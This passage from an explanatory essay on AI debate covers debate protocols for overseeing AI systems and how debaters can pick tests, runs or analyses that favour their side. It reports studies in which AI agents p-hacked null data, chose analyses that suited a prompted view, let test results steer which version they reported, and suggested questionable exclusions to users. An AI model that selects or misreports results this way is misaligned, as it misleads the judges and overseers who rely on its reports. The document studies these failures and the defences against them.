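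This precision makes more work for the provers. If they know nothing about the models in advance, they may have to query them on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with *d*, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this. The theorem therefore mainly shows how little the learner has to do. The provers' task becomes feasible if a small fixed error is also allowed. With *ε* = 0.1 and a fixed error of 0.001, the provers would run the models on roughly 100,000 inputs and do about 100 experiments.

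### Steps that need human judgement

Calculation cannot settle whether a medical study has a serious flaw or whether a contract clause is fair. The theory of doubly-efficient debate extends the search for a disputed step to procedures that include such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that the procedure can consult at any step. Debaters can predict how people would answer, but only the judge can ask them.

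The simplest protocol resembles binary search. One debater states the procedure's state at the halfway point, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one step remains. In a second version, debater A writes out the whole record, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose the procedure takes *T* steps and its questions to people are at most *l* bits long. By the theorem for this version, the honest debater can always win with work proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work is proportional to *l* log *T*, and the number of questions the judge puts to people doesn't grow with *T*.

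People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat an answer as a probability. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If B disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three quarters.

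Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *Kδ*. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition easily because one wrong answer hardly affects it, but a procedure that checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because any single mistake reverses the result. Under this condition, the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to *K*².

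That number doesn't depend on *T*, but it can still be enormous. With the protocol's stated constants, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Better constants may well be possible, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

The honest debater must also be able to write out every step in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written-out version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short. The debaters would then have to expand only the parts in dispute.

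*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a pull request. The critic says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers use a different version. The judge only has to check which version is installed, because the critic knew where the fault was.

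### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one divides it in two and makes the same kind of claim about each part.

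In refereed delegation, the honest server has run the program and knows the correct state at every midpoint, so it knows which half to dispute. Here the honest debater knows only that the final answer is wrong, so it may not know which half to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, since a primality proof looks quite different from a claim about an enormous range of numbers. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters could support a wrong answer with a series of plausible claims. Each claim was likely to be true if the answer was right, and had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer was wrong. After enough of these claims, at least one was false, but neither side knew which. Honest arguments could be just as long, and a judge who checked one step of either kind of argument would usually find it correct.

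In prover-estimator debate, the honest critic's task changes to estimating probabilities. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. At each level, she gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

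Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Bob therefore no longer loses just for failing to find the mistake.

An honest Alice needs an argument that can survive such doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. If there are *d* levels and Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in a stable argument, she can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does. But for every strategy Alice might use, stable or not, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to

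P(Alice's answer is right) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where Bob can make *η* smaller by doing more computation. An Alice who is always wrong therefore gets almost nothing.

Three researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem, then became coauthors of the paper. The corrected result still has practical drawbacks. Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, which exceeds a billion for *q* = 10. Alice also has to commit to a strategy before Bob replies, because his reply depends on it. The limit on her reward holds only on average over many questions.

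For code, stability means that Alice should support a program with many tests, none of them decisive. If she submits one giant function whose bugs neither debater can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities. He can do the same when the program is correct but its only justification is a long argument in which every step has to hold. Barnes raised this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She originally wanted to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and she doesn't think the protocol does that. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

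### A protocol with a matching limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later protocol that simplifies Bob's task, and shows the minimum resources any such protocol needs. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim at random for further debate.

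Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If most of the papers do not support it, Alice must have misdescribed at least 17 of those 66. Bob therefore has about a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim by guessing at random. If Alice had listed only 50, one mistake would be enough to reverse the majority, and Bob might have only a one in 50 chance. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

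Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to the stability measure *ρ*. It also determines how often Bob chooses each subclaim. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything at the lowest level would involve 970,299 claims.

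Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them. Any such protocol needs a number of queries proportional to *ρ*^*d*, counting the queries that the debaters answer by predicting what people would say.

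The limit also applies to ordinary computations, in which every step must be right. Dividing such a computation in half gives *ρ* = 2, because an error in either half makes the result wrong. Over 20 levels, *ρ*^*d* is 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is the number of steps in the example of refereed delegation. The referee can settle the dispute in 20 rounds only because the honest server has already run every step.

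These protocols also need an opponent who is honest and roughly as capable as the first debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and show that one AI system can sometimes convince a judge by itself. Their main condition, which is much like stability, is that changing a small share *ε* of the human answers must not change the result. The judge can then check a random selection, using as few as roughly 1/*ε* questions. They cite a proof that no general single-prover method exists for computations without this property.

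### What a replay leaves open

A perfect replay proves only that a particular program gives a particular output. Suppose a client wants to know how many leap years there are from 1601 to 2400, and asks several servers to count the years for which the two-line leap-year function returns True. Every honest server will report 200, so the referee has no dispute to settle. The correct number is 194, but if a dishonest server reported that, the referee would rule against it because the program's output is 200.

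The same is true of Verde, where the client supplies the model, data and settings. If some of the final test questions also appeared in the training data, every trainer can reproduce the high score exactly, but the score will be a poor measure of how the model handles new questions.

Doubly-efficient debate can address part of this problem. In one version, the AI system proposes its own procedure and justifies it step by step, and its opponent can dispute any step. The plan for the caffeine review, for example, includes only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. Two servers could reproduce the statistics exactly, but a person would still have to decide whether exam results are a good measure of learning.

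## Choosing tests and experiments that favour one side

A referee can establish what a program returned, but somebody still has to choose the program and its inputs. A debater that makes this choice can pick runs whose true results support its own side. It doesn't have to invent an output or tamper with the runner, so defences against those tricks don't help.

### Fifty genuine passes

Suppose a proposer defends the two-line leap-year function, which gives the wrong answer for six of the 800 years from 1601 to 2400. The proposer knows where the fault is, so it submits 50 tests that leave out every year ending in 00. The runner executes all 50, and the function passes them.

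Before the tests, the judge thought the program had a 50% chance of being correct. A naive judge treats the 50 years as random draws and supposes that a faulty program would fail on about 5% of inputs. Such a program would pass 50 random tests with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the judge's confidence rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.077) ≈ 93%.

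A judge who knows that the proposer picked the years has to consider how likely the proposer was to get 50 passes from a faulty program. That probability is close to 100%, because any program that isn't badly broken handles at least 50 years correctly, and the proposer could pick those. The passes were about equally likely whether the program was correct or faulty, so this judge's confidence stays at about 50%.

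The judge might also wonder why the tests include no century years. They are the obvious hard cases, and a proposer with a correct program has no reason to avoid them. Suppose that 80% of proposers with correct programs would include one, and that proposers with faulty programs never do. Then the omission lowers the judge's confidence to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the judge had drawn the years at random, the omission would be little evidence of a fault, since about 60% of random sets of 50 contain no century year.

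The same 50 passing tests can therefore justify a confidence of 93%, 50% or 17%, depending on how the proposer chose them. A judge can notice that century years are missing from the tests only if they already know that those years are special, and in that case they could have tested 1900 themselves.

### Three ways to select results

This proposer had to know the calendar rule to choose which tests to run. A proposer that didn't know the rule could get the same effect by running many tests and reporting only some of them. For example, it could test all 800 years and show the judge 50 of the 794 passes.

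This second method is especially powerful with statistics. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. That probability is the result's p-value. If a debater makes 20 independent comparisons and there is no true effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The debater can then report the significant comparison and omit the other 19.

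A third method is to design the experiment so that its result is likely to favour the debater's side. The designer chooses the metric, the baseline for comparison and the rule for when to stop. If 94% of messages are legitimate, a spam filter that never blocks anything sorts 94% of them correctly, so 94% accuracy doesn't show that a filter is useful. When there is no true effect, a debater who checks the results five times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant one, gets a significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The debater may report everything it did and still mislead a judge who doesn't understand the design.

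### What a designer can get from a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much someone can gain by designing an investigation, even if the judge reasons perfectly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, believes 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

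Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so with probability *x* when the defendant is innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, so *x* can be as high as 3/7. Incriminating results then occur with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though the judge knows only 30% are guilty.

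Half of those convicted are innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as by acquitting everyone, so the investigation helps only the prosecutor.

A proposer whose programs are correct 30% of the time could do the same with tests that every correct program and three in seven faulty ones pass. The judge's best defence is to demand more certainty. If the judge accepts a program only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct, the proposer must choose tests that no more than one in 21 faulty programs pass. At that limit, the judge accepts a third of all programs, and nine in ten of those are correct.

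The model rests on two assumptions that real debates may not meet. The first is that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once it is known. This can be enforced in a debate only if every run goes through the runner. The second is that the judge knows *x*, the chance that an innocent defendant looks guilty. For a set of tests written by an AI system, *x* corresponds to the share of faulty programs that pass, and usually nobody has measured it.

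### When the judge sees the best of several results

An examiner may let candidates choose which questions to answer, and a researcher may give a new treatment to the healthiest patients. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares data selected in such ways with the same amount of random data. The selected data can be more informative to an evaluator who knows how many results there were to choose from.

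To illustrate the argument, suppose that a new way of training a model has a true benefit of either 0 or 1, and that each experiment measures the benefit with some random error. A debater either runs one experiment, or runs ten and shows the judge only the best result. In both cases, the judge sets a cut-off at which they wrongly accept a useless method 31% of the time. The table shows how often the judge rejects a useful method.

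| Type of error | One random result | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 31% | 9% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 16% | 35% |

With normal errors (the bell curve), very large errors are rare, so the best of ten results falls within a fairly narrow range and is a good guide to the true benefit. With exponential errors, large outliers are more common, and the best result varies more than a single random one. More generally, let *F*(*e*) be the probability that an error is at most *e*. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when the evaluator sees one result, selection always helps if the logarithm of −log *F* is concave (it curves downwards) and always harms if it is convex.

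The judge has to know that it is seeing the best of ten results. If it thinks it is seeing a single random result and keeps the old cut-off, then with normal errors it accepts useless methods 97.5% of the time. If the debater discards every result below a certain level, instead of showing the best of a known number, the judge loses information even with normal errors.

Choosing which tests to report is very damaging when a test can only pass or fail. If a faulty program passes 90% of possible tests, one random test has a 10% chance of exposing the fault. If the proposer runs ten random tests and reports only one that passed, the fault stays hidden unless all ten fail, which happens about once in ten billion attempts.

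### When competition brings out the truth

Debate relies on an opponent to reveal what a party would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when this works, assuming the decision-maker can verify the information the parties provide. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' interests, like the judge who noticed the missing century years. If a judge assumes the worst about whatever a party leaves out, anyone with a good case has a reason to reveal everything.

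If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, as the judge in an AI debate usually is, competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out all the information. It can be enough if their interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the argument that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, one of the parties wants it known. A proposer and a critic arguing over one program seem to meet this condition, because the proposer wants the truth known if the program is correct, and the critic wants it known if the program is faulty.

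Two rivals who each promote their own product may not. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of consumers, and whether one drug works for a consumer is independent of whether the other does. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company either hides the evidence about its own drug or reveals to each consumer how well it would work for them. The table gives the shares of consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

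| | Company 2 hides | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 hides | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only company 1 reveals its evidence, the 20% of consumers for whom its drug works well all buy it. Half of the remaining 80% always buy something, so they buy company 2's drug. Each company sells more by hiding its evidence, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal their evidence, so competition here makes consumers less informed.

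The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would then gain by revealing the other's weaknesses. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that, whatever the parties want, competition never reveals strictly less than collusion would if each party can by itself produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Without this condition, competition reveals less for some preferences.

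For AI debaters, this means each side must be able to run anything the other can. DebateCoder comes close, because each model can test its opponent's program. A debate does not meet the condition if the proposer has run a simulation for three weeks on its own computers and the critic can only read the summary.

Equal access helps little without equal skill, since a critic can't submit a test it hasn't thought of. Without tools, GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% of the faulty contest programs described earlier. If a judge gives a program a 50% chance of being correct and a critic that good fails to break it, the judge's confidence should rise to about 84%. With a critic that breaks only 16% of faulty programs, like the untrained Qwen model without tools, it should rise to about 54%. A judge who doesn't know how good the critic is can't tell which figure applies.

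Both sides may also hold the same false belief. If a proposer and a critic learned from the same material that 1900 was a leap year, neither knows there is an error to point out, however strongly their interests conflict. The judge may even become more confident in the mistake because nobody challenged it in the debate.

Two proposers may both know that their own programs are faulty. If the judge has to choose one program, each proposer gains by exposing the other's fault, and both faults may come out. If the judge can accept both, neither gains by attacking, and an attack may provoke a damaging reply. In the February 2026 debates between two proposers, the judge could accept both, and it wrongly endorsed 90% of the faulty programs. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties speak in turn, they may also all stay silent, because each expects that disclosing anything would prompt further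 disclosures it would dislike.

Their model assumes that evidence costs nothing and that nobody can bury it under useless messages. When a program is supposed to work for every input, costs favour an honest critic, who needs only one failing input. With statistical claims, costs can favour a debater with little regard for the truth. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent could produce one more analysis of a dataset for about 1.6 cents, while establishing where that analysis lay in the range of reasonable ones cost about $100. At those prices, a debater could produce thousands of analyses for the cost of putting one of them in context.

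### How often AI agents select their results

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much AI agents select results when they analyse data. Although the agents weren't debating, they could choose what to run and what to report, as debaters can.

The largest effect comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of whom received support. They measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, at six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers asked an agent for one compelling, defensible finding that could motivate a team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the statistical model.

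OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. Two stronger models did so less often, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result in only about 60% of datasets, so GPT-6-Luna must have made other choices too, such as which participants to include. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, although the agent was also asked to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

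The agent's analyses would have been sound if it had chosen them in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran its programs on new simulated data with no effect, the programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. A critic looking for a mistake in the code might therefore find none. The problem also appeared with data from three published experiments. The researchers shuffled the real treatment or added an imaginary one so that there was no effect to find, but the agent reported significant effects in 97% of 102 datasets.

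Agents can favour one side without being asked for a striking result. Miao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions included a short paragraph expressing one view, and other agents' instructions included one expressing the opposite view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report as its final result.

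On immigration, the two groups of agents reached opposite conclusions, and the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. In the first round, the groups' results had been nearly identical on all four questions. The gap grew as agents reacted differently to what they found. When a simple model linked immigration to lower support for welfare, one agent treated this as a finding, while an agent with the opposite view called it a distortion caused by differences between countries and added a correction. Agents then widened the gap further by picking final analyses that suited their views.

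Another AI system reviewed the individual reports and passed 86% of them. A majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields passed 31 of a sample of 40. In the agents' logs, 4,392 analyses of the immigration question had passed review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one, so a debater on either side could have chosen from more than a thousand acceptable analyses.

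A second study of the same question, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), found less bias. Claude Code and Codex each performed 20 independent analyses. Giving them an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The agents were more vulnerable to bias when they had to turn an estimate into a verdict. The two studies are hard to reconcile, but their agents may have searched for different lengths of time. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the agents showed hardly any bias until they began reacting to their own results.

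Instructions also affect an agent's conclusions more when they push harder for one side. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to hunt for support. Between these extremes, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. A separate AI auditor, which could read the full record of each run, rejected a third of the analyses, including 57% of those with the most aggressive instructions. The instructions still affected the conclusions of the analyses that passed.

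Agents that conduct machine-learning research can select results even when no one suggests it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. Each system runs several versions of an experiment and uses an internal score to decide which to continue with or report. The system should choose by performance on the training and validation data, and keep the test data for a final check. In sets of five experiments, the researchers reversed only the test results, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

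One system, The AI Scientist v2, chose the best version 82% of the time before the change and 31.5% afterwards. It never chose the worst version before the change, but afterwards it did so 49% of the time because that version had a good test result. The other system, Agent Laboratory, showed the same bias less strongly. The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy benchmarks. When asked to choose from 20 benchmarks with meaningless names, it chose from the easiest group 18% of the time. This rose to 47% when it could see previous best scores, which were higher on easier benchmarks.

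Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two metrics. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four benchmarks on the list, which is careless but doesn't favour any particular result. Both systems are old by now, but a better model would not automatically correct the bias, which came from letting the internal score use test results.

People also ask agents to help with this. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help employees analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. One employee asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In some sessions, the agent recommended questionable techniques such as removing measurements from unfavourable days. Auditors now check completed sessions for searches across metrics or periods, exclusions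 added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.

### Fixing the tests in advance

If both sides agree on the tests before anyone runs the program, neither can leave out a result it dislikes. For statistical claims, choosing tests in advance also makes it easier to detect real effects than correcting for selection afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated their simulations with a programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test chosen in advance would detect this 79% of the time, while their correction for the agent's selection, described below, detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets.

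A party may have run the tests privately before proposing them. This is easy with a language model because another attempt takes minutes and leaves no trace unless someone keeps a log. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before analysing their data, can't protect research that uses language models. As its title suggests, researchers could instead commit to an analysis that the next model will carry out, which they can't rehearse because that model doesn't exist yet. In a debate, the two sides could agree on an analysis and then apply it to data that neither has seen.

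The agreement also has to specify more than the quantity to be estimated. Bertran and colleagues told every agent in advance which quantity to estimate, but the agents could still choose how to clean the data and which other factors to adjust for. Miao and colleagues still found a gap between agents with opposing views after fixing the quantity in advance. Agreeing on the complete analysis program is safer, but a program with a bad baseline or an unsuitable metric will reproduce the same misleading result every time.

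### Who picks the inputs

The judge can stop a proposer from choosing easy inputs by drawing them at random after the proposer submits the program. Fifty passes are then as strong evidence as the naive judge took them to be. But random draws often miss rare faults, such as the one in the leap-year function, and whoever sets the range of inputs can still influence the result.

An opponent can pick much harder inputs, which is fair when the claim is that a program always works. When the claim is about an average, the opponent's choice is as misleading as the proposer's. A filter that correctly sorts 94% of 50,000 messages misfiles the other 3,000. If an opponent with access to the messages picks 50 of those 3,000, the filter will fail every test even though the claim of 94% accuracy is true.

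The judge can combine the two methods by letting the critic name a kind of input and then drawing examples of it at random. In the leap-year case, the critic might suspect century years without knowing which ones fail. The range contains eight century years, and the function is wrong for six. The chance that five random draws from these eight all miss the fault is (2/8)^5, or about 0.1%. For the spam filter, the critic could name messages with attachments, and the judge would learn how accurate the filter is on those. The judge also needs to know how common such messages are, because low accuracy on one kind of message may not refute a claim about all messages.

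### Limits and logs

Limiting the number of runs makes it harder to get a favourable result by luck. If there is no true effect, three independent comparisons at the 5% significance level produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time, compared with 64% for 20. But a limit can't stop a proposer who already knows which inputs are safe from testing only those, and it may prevent an honest critic from finding a rare fault. Either side can also get round the limit by experimenting on their own computers first.

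A full log shows the judge how many runs were done and which results a debater left out. If the log shows 20 comparisons, the judge could require a p-value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a model looking for four kinds of research malpractice was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a judge shouldn't treat an accusation from such a model as proof.

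Counting the runs in a log can still understate the amount of selection. Suppose an agent looks at a chart, sees a large difference among young women, and tests only that group. The log contains one test, but the agent would have tested a different group if the chart had looked different. Some agents try to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they considered. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't make the results valid, because the agents decide which analyses to count after looking at the data.

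Their solution makes use of the fact that people can reset an AI agent and run it again. They give fresh copies of the agent random subsets of the data and record how often the copies choose the original analysis. Let *u* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of copies that choose the analysis when it looks at least that favourable in their subset, and *a*₀ the share that choose it otherwise. The corrected p-value is

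*ua*₁ / (*ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀).

If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis whether or not it looks favourable, the p-value stays the same. Suppose instead that the agent reports *u* = 0.01, and copies of the agent choose the analysis 10% of the time when it looks favourable but only 0.3% of the time when it doesn't. The corrected p-value is then about 0.25, which is no longer strong evidence.

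In the simulated trials with no effect, this reduced the share of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. It took 640 extra agent runs per dataset. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no copy chose the original analysis again, so there was no corrected estimate. The method also assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing results, as the employees in the product experiments did. To use the method in a debate, the judge would need a copy of the debater's agent and its exact instructions.

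Miao and colleagues compare the reported analysis with others that agents produce from the same data. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If 2% of the analyses give an effect at least as large, the m-value is 0.04. A low m-value is a reason for the judge to ask the debater to justify its choices, but it shouldn't settle the dispute, because an unusual analysis can also be the best one. The agents that produce the other analyses may also be biased, so each side could object to how they were instructed.

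### Testing the tests

The judge can also use mutation testing to measure how well a set of tests catches faults. Someone makes small changes to the program, each of which should alter its behaviour, and the runner counts how many of the altered versions fail at least one test. This works even if nobody has a correct program to compare with.

For the leap-year function, one altered version might replace the 4 with a 5. The proposer's 50 test years would almost certainly catch this, which makes the tests look good. Another version might return False for every century year. It passes all 50 tests, as the original does, but gives a different answer for 1900. The tests therefore don't show which version is right, and the judge knows that someone should try a century year.

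With enough realistic faults, the share of altered versions that pass gives the judge an estimate of *x*, which the prosecutor's judge knew but a judge of programs usually doesn't. If 40 of 100 faulty versions pass a set of tests, passing those tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. The quality of the estimate depends on which faults are planted. A proposer would prefer obvious faults that make its tests look thorough, so the critic or the judge should choose them. Even then, the faults may not resemble the mistakes that AI systems make, as OpenAI found with the bugs its contractors inserted for CriticGPT. Planted faults also can't reveal when the tests and the program share a misunderstanding of the specification.

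## Claims about data analyses and machine-learning experiments

A program that gets the year 1900 wrong will get it wrong every time, so one run can refute the claim that it is correct. Many claims about research can't be refuted this way. Suppose a proposer trains one model with method A and one with method B. They score 71.0% and 70.5%, and the proposer claims that A is better. A critic repeats the comparison, and B wins. Neither result settles the matter, because training depends partly on chance. The software uses random numbers to set the model's starting parameters and shuffle the data, so a different seed (the number that starts the random sequence) gives a slightly different score. The claim that A is better is therefore a claim about average scores over many seeds.

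Other claims have the same difficulty. An analysis can fail to support its conclusion even if every number in it is right. Whether a result reproduces depends on how close two numbers have to be to count as the same.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a method's scores across seeds, and *δ* the true difference between the two methods. If each method gets *n* runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be about 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. Setting *δ* = 2.8*σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

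*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*².

If scores typically vary by 1 point and the true difference is 0.5 points, each method needs 64 runs. A difference of 0.25 points would need 256.

With only five runs each, a real difference of 0.5 points would be significant about 10% of the time, so a critic who reports that five runs "found no benefit" has shown very little. A proposer who does find a significant benefit will have overestimated it, because with so few runs the observed difference must be at least about 1.5 points to be significant, which is three times the real difference.

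A model's test score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include, and running more seeds doesn't remove this source of error. If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the selection of questions alone gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions cancels some of this error.

### What a small experiment can add

A critic without the compute for 128 runs can still look for a specific weakness. The simplest check is to rerun the winning method with new seeds. If the proposer ran it ten times and reported the best score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average, and a few new runs will usually score lower.

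Removing one component of a system shows whether it deserves the credit for a result. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checks the claims in research papers and runs their code where it can. One of its examples is a paper on generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. The paper credited most of the improvement in quality to a language model that planned the scene. But in the paper's own experiments, removing that model worsened the quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a step that improved the textures worsened it by 15.38.

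FactReview also tested whether the written instructions had any effect. It ran the same scene with the same seed, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". In both runs, the program passed identical descriptions to the software that drew the scene. Two runs were enough to cast serious doubt on the claim that the text controlled the result. A model that had read only the paper and the code's documentation accepted the claim.

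A critic can also change the baseline. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)* describes research runs in which an AI critic reviewed an agent's plans. The critic never changed the agent's choice of question, but in every run it changed the comparison or the measure. In one run, it made the agent show that its method improved on a strong baseline built from public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. In another, it pointed out that one of the agent's findings had to be true mathematically, so no experiment could have contradicted it.

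Leaked test data can make a bad method look excellent. *ImportAI 449* describes agents that had to improve small language models and obtained the benchmark's test questions, then used them as training data. A critic can search the training data for test questions, retrain the model without them, or test it on new questions of the same kind. Reading the code may be enough to find the leak. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and one checked the code and confirmed a data leak reported by a reviewer based on GPT-5.2. Another scientist checked a different criticism by asking Claude Opus 4.6 whether it was true, which is much weaker confirmation.

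### Choosing an experiment on which the two sides disagree

A judge who can pay for only one or two experiments should avoid those whose results both sides already expect. For example, the judge can ask each side to predict the result of every proposed experiment, then pay for the one where the predictions differ most per dollar.

Suppose method A scores 2 points higher than method B. The proposer attributes the difference to a new component in A, but the critic argues that A won because it trained for longer.

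| Experiment | Lead over B, proposer's prediction | Lead over B, critic's prediction | Cost | Difference per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both methods with new seeds | 2.0 | 2.0 | $800 | 0 |
| Train B for as long as A | 1.8 | 0.3 | $600 | 0.25 |
| Remove the new component from A | 0.5 | 1.7 | $600 | 0.20 |
| Repeat with a model ten times larger | 2.0 | 0.4 | $8,000 | 0.02 |

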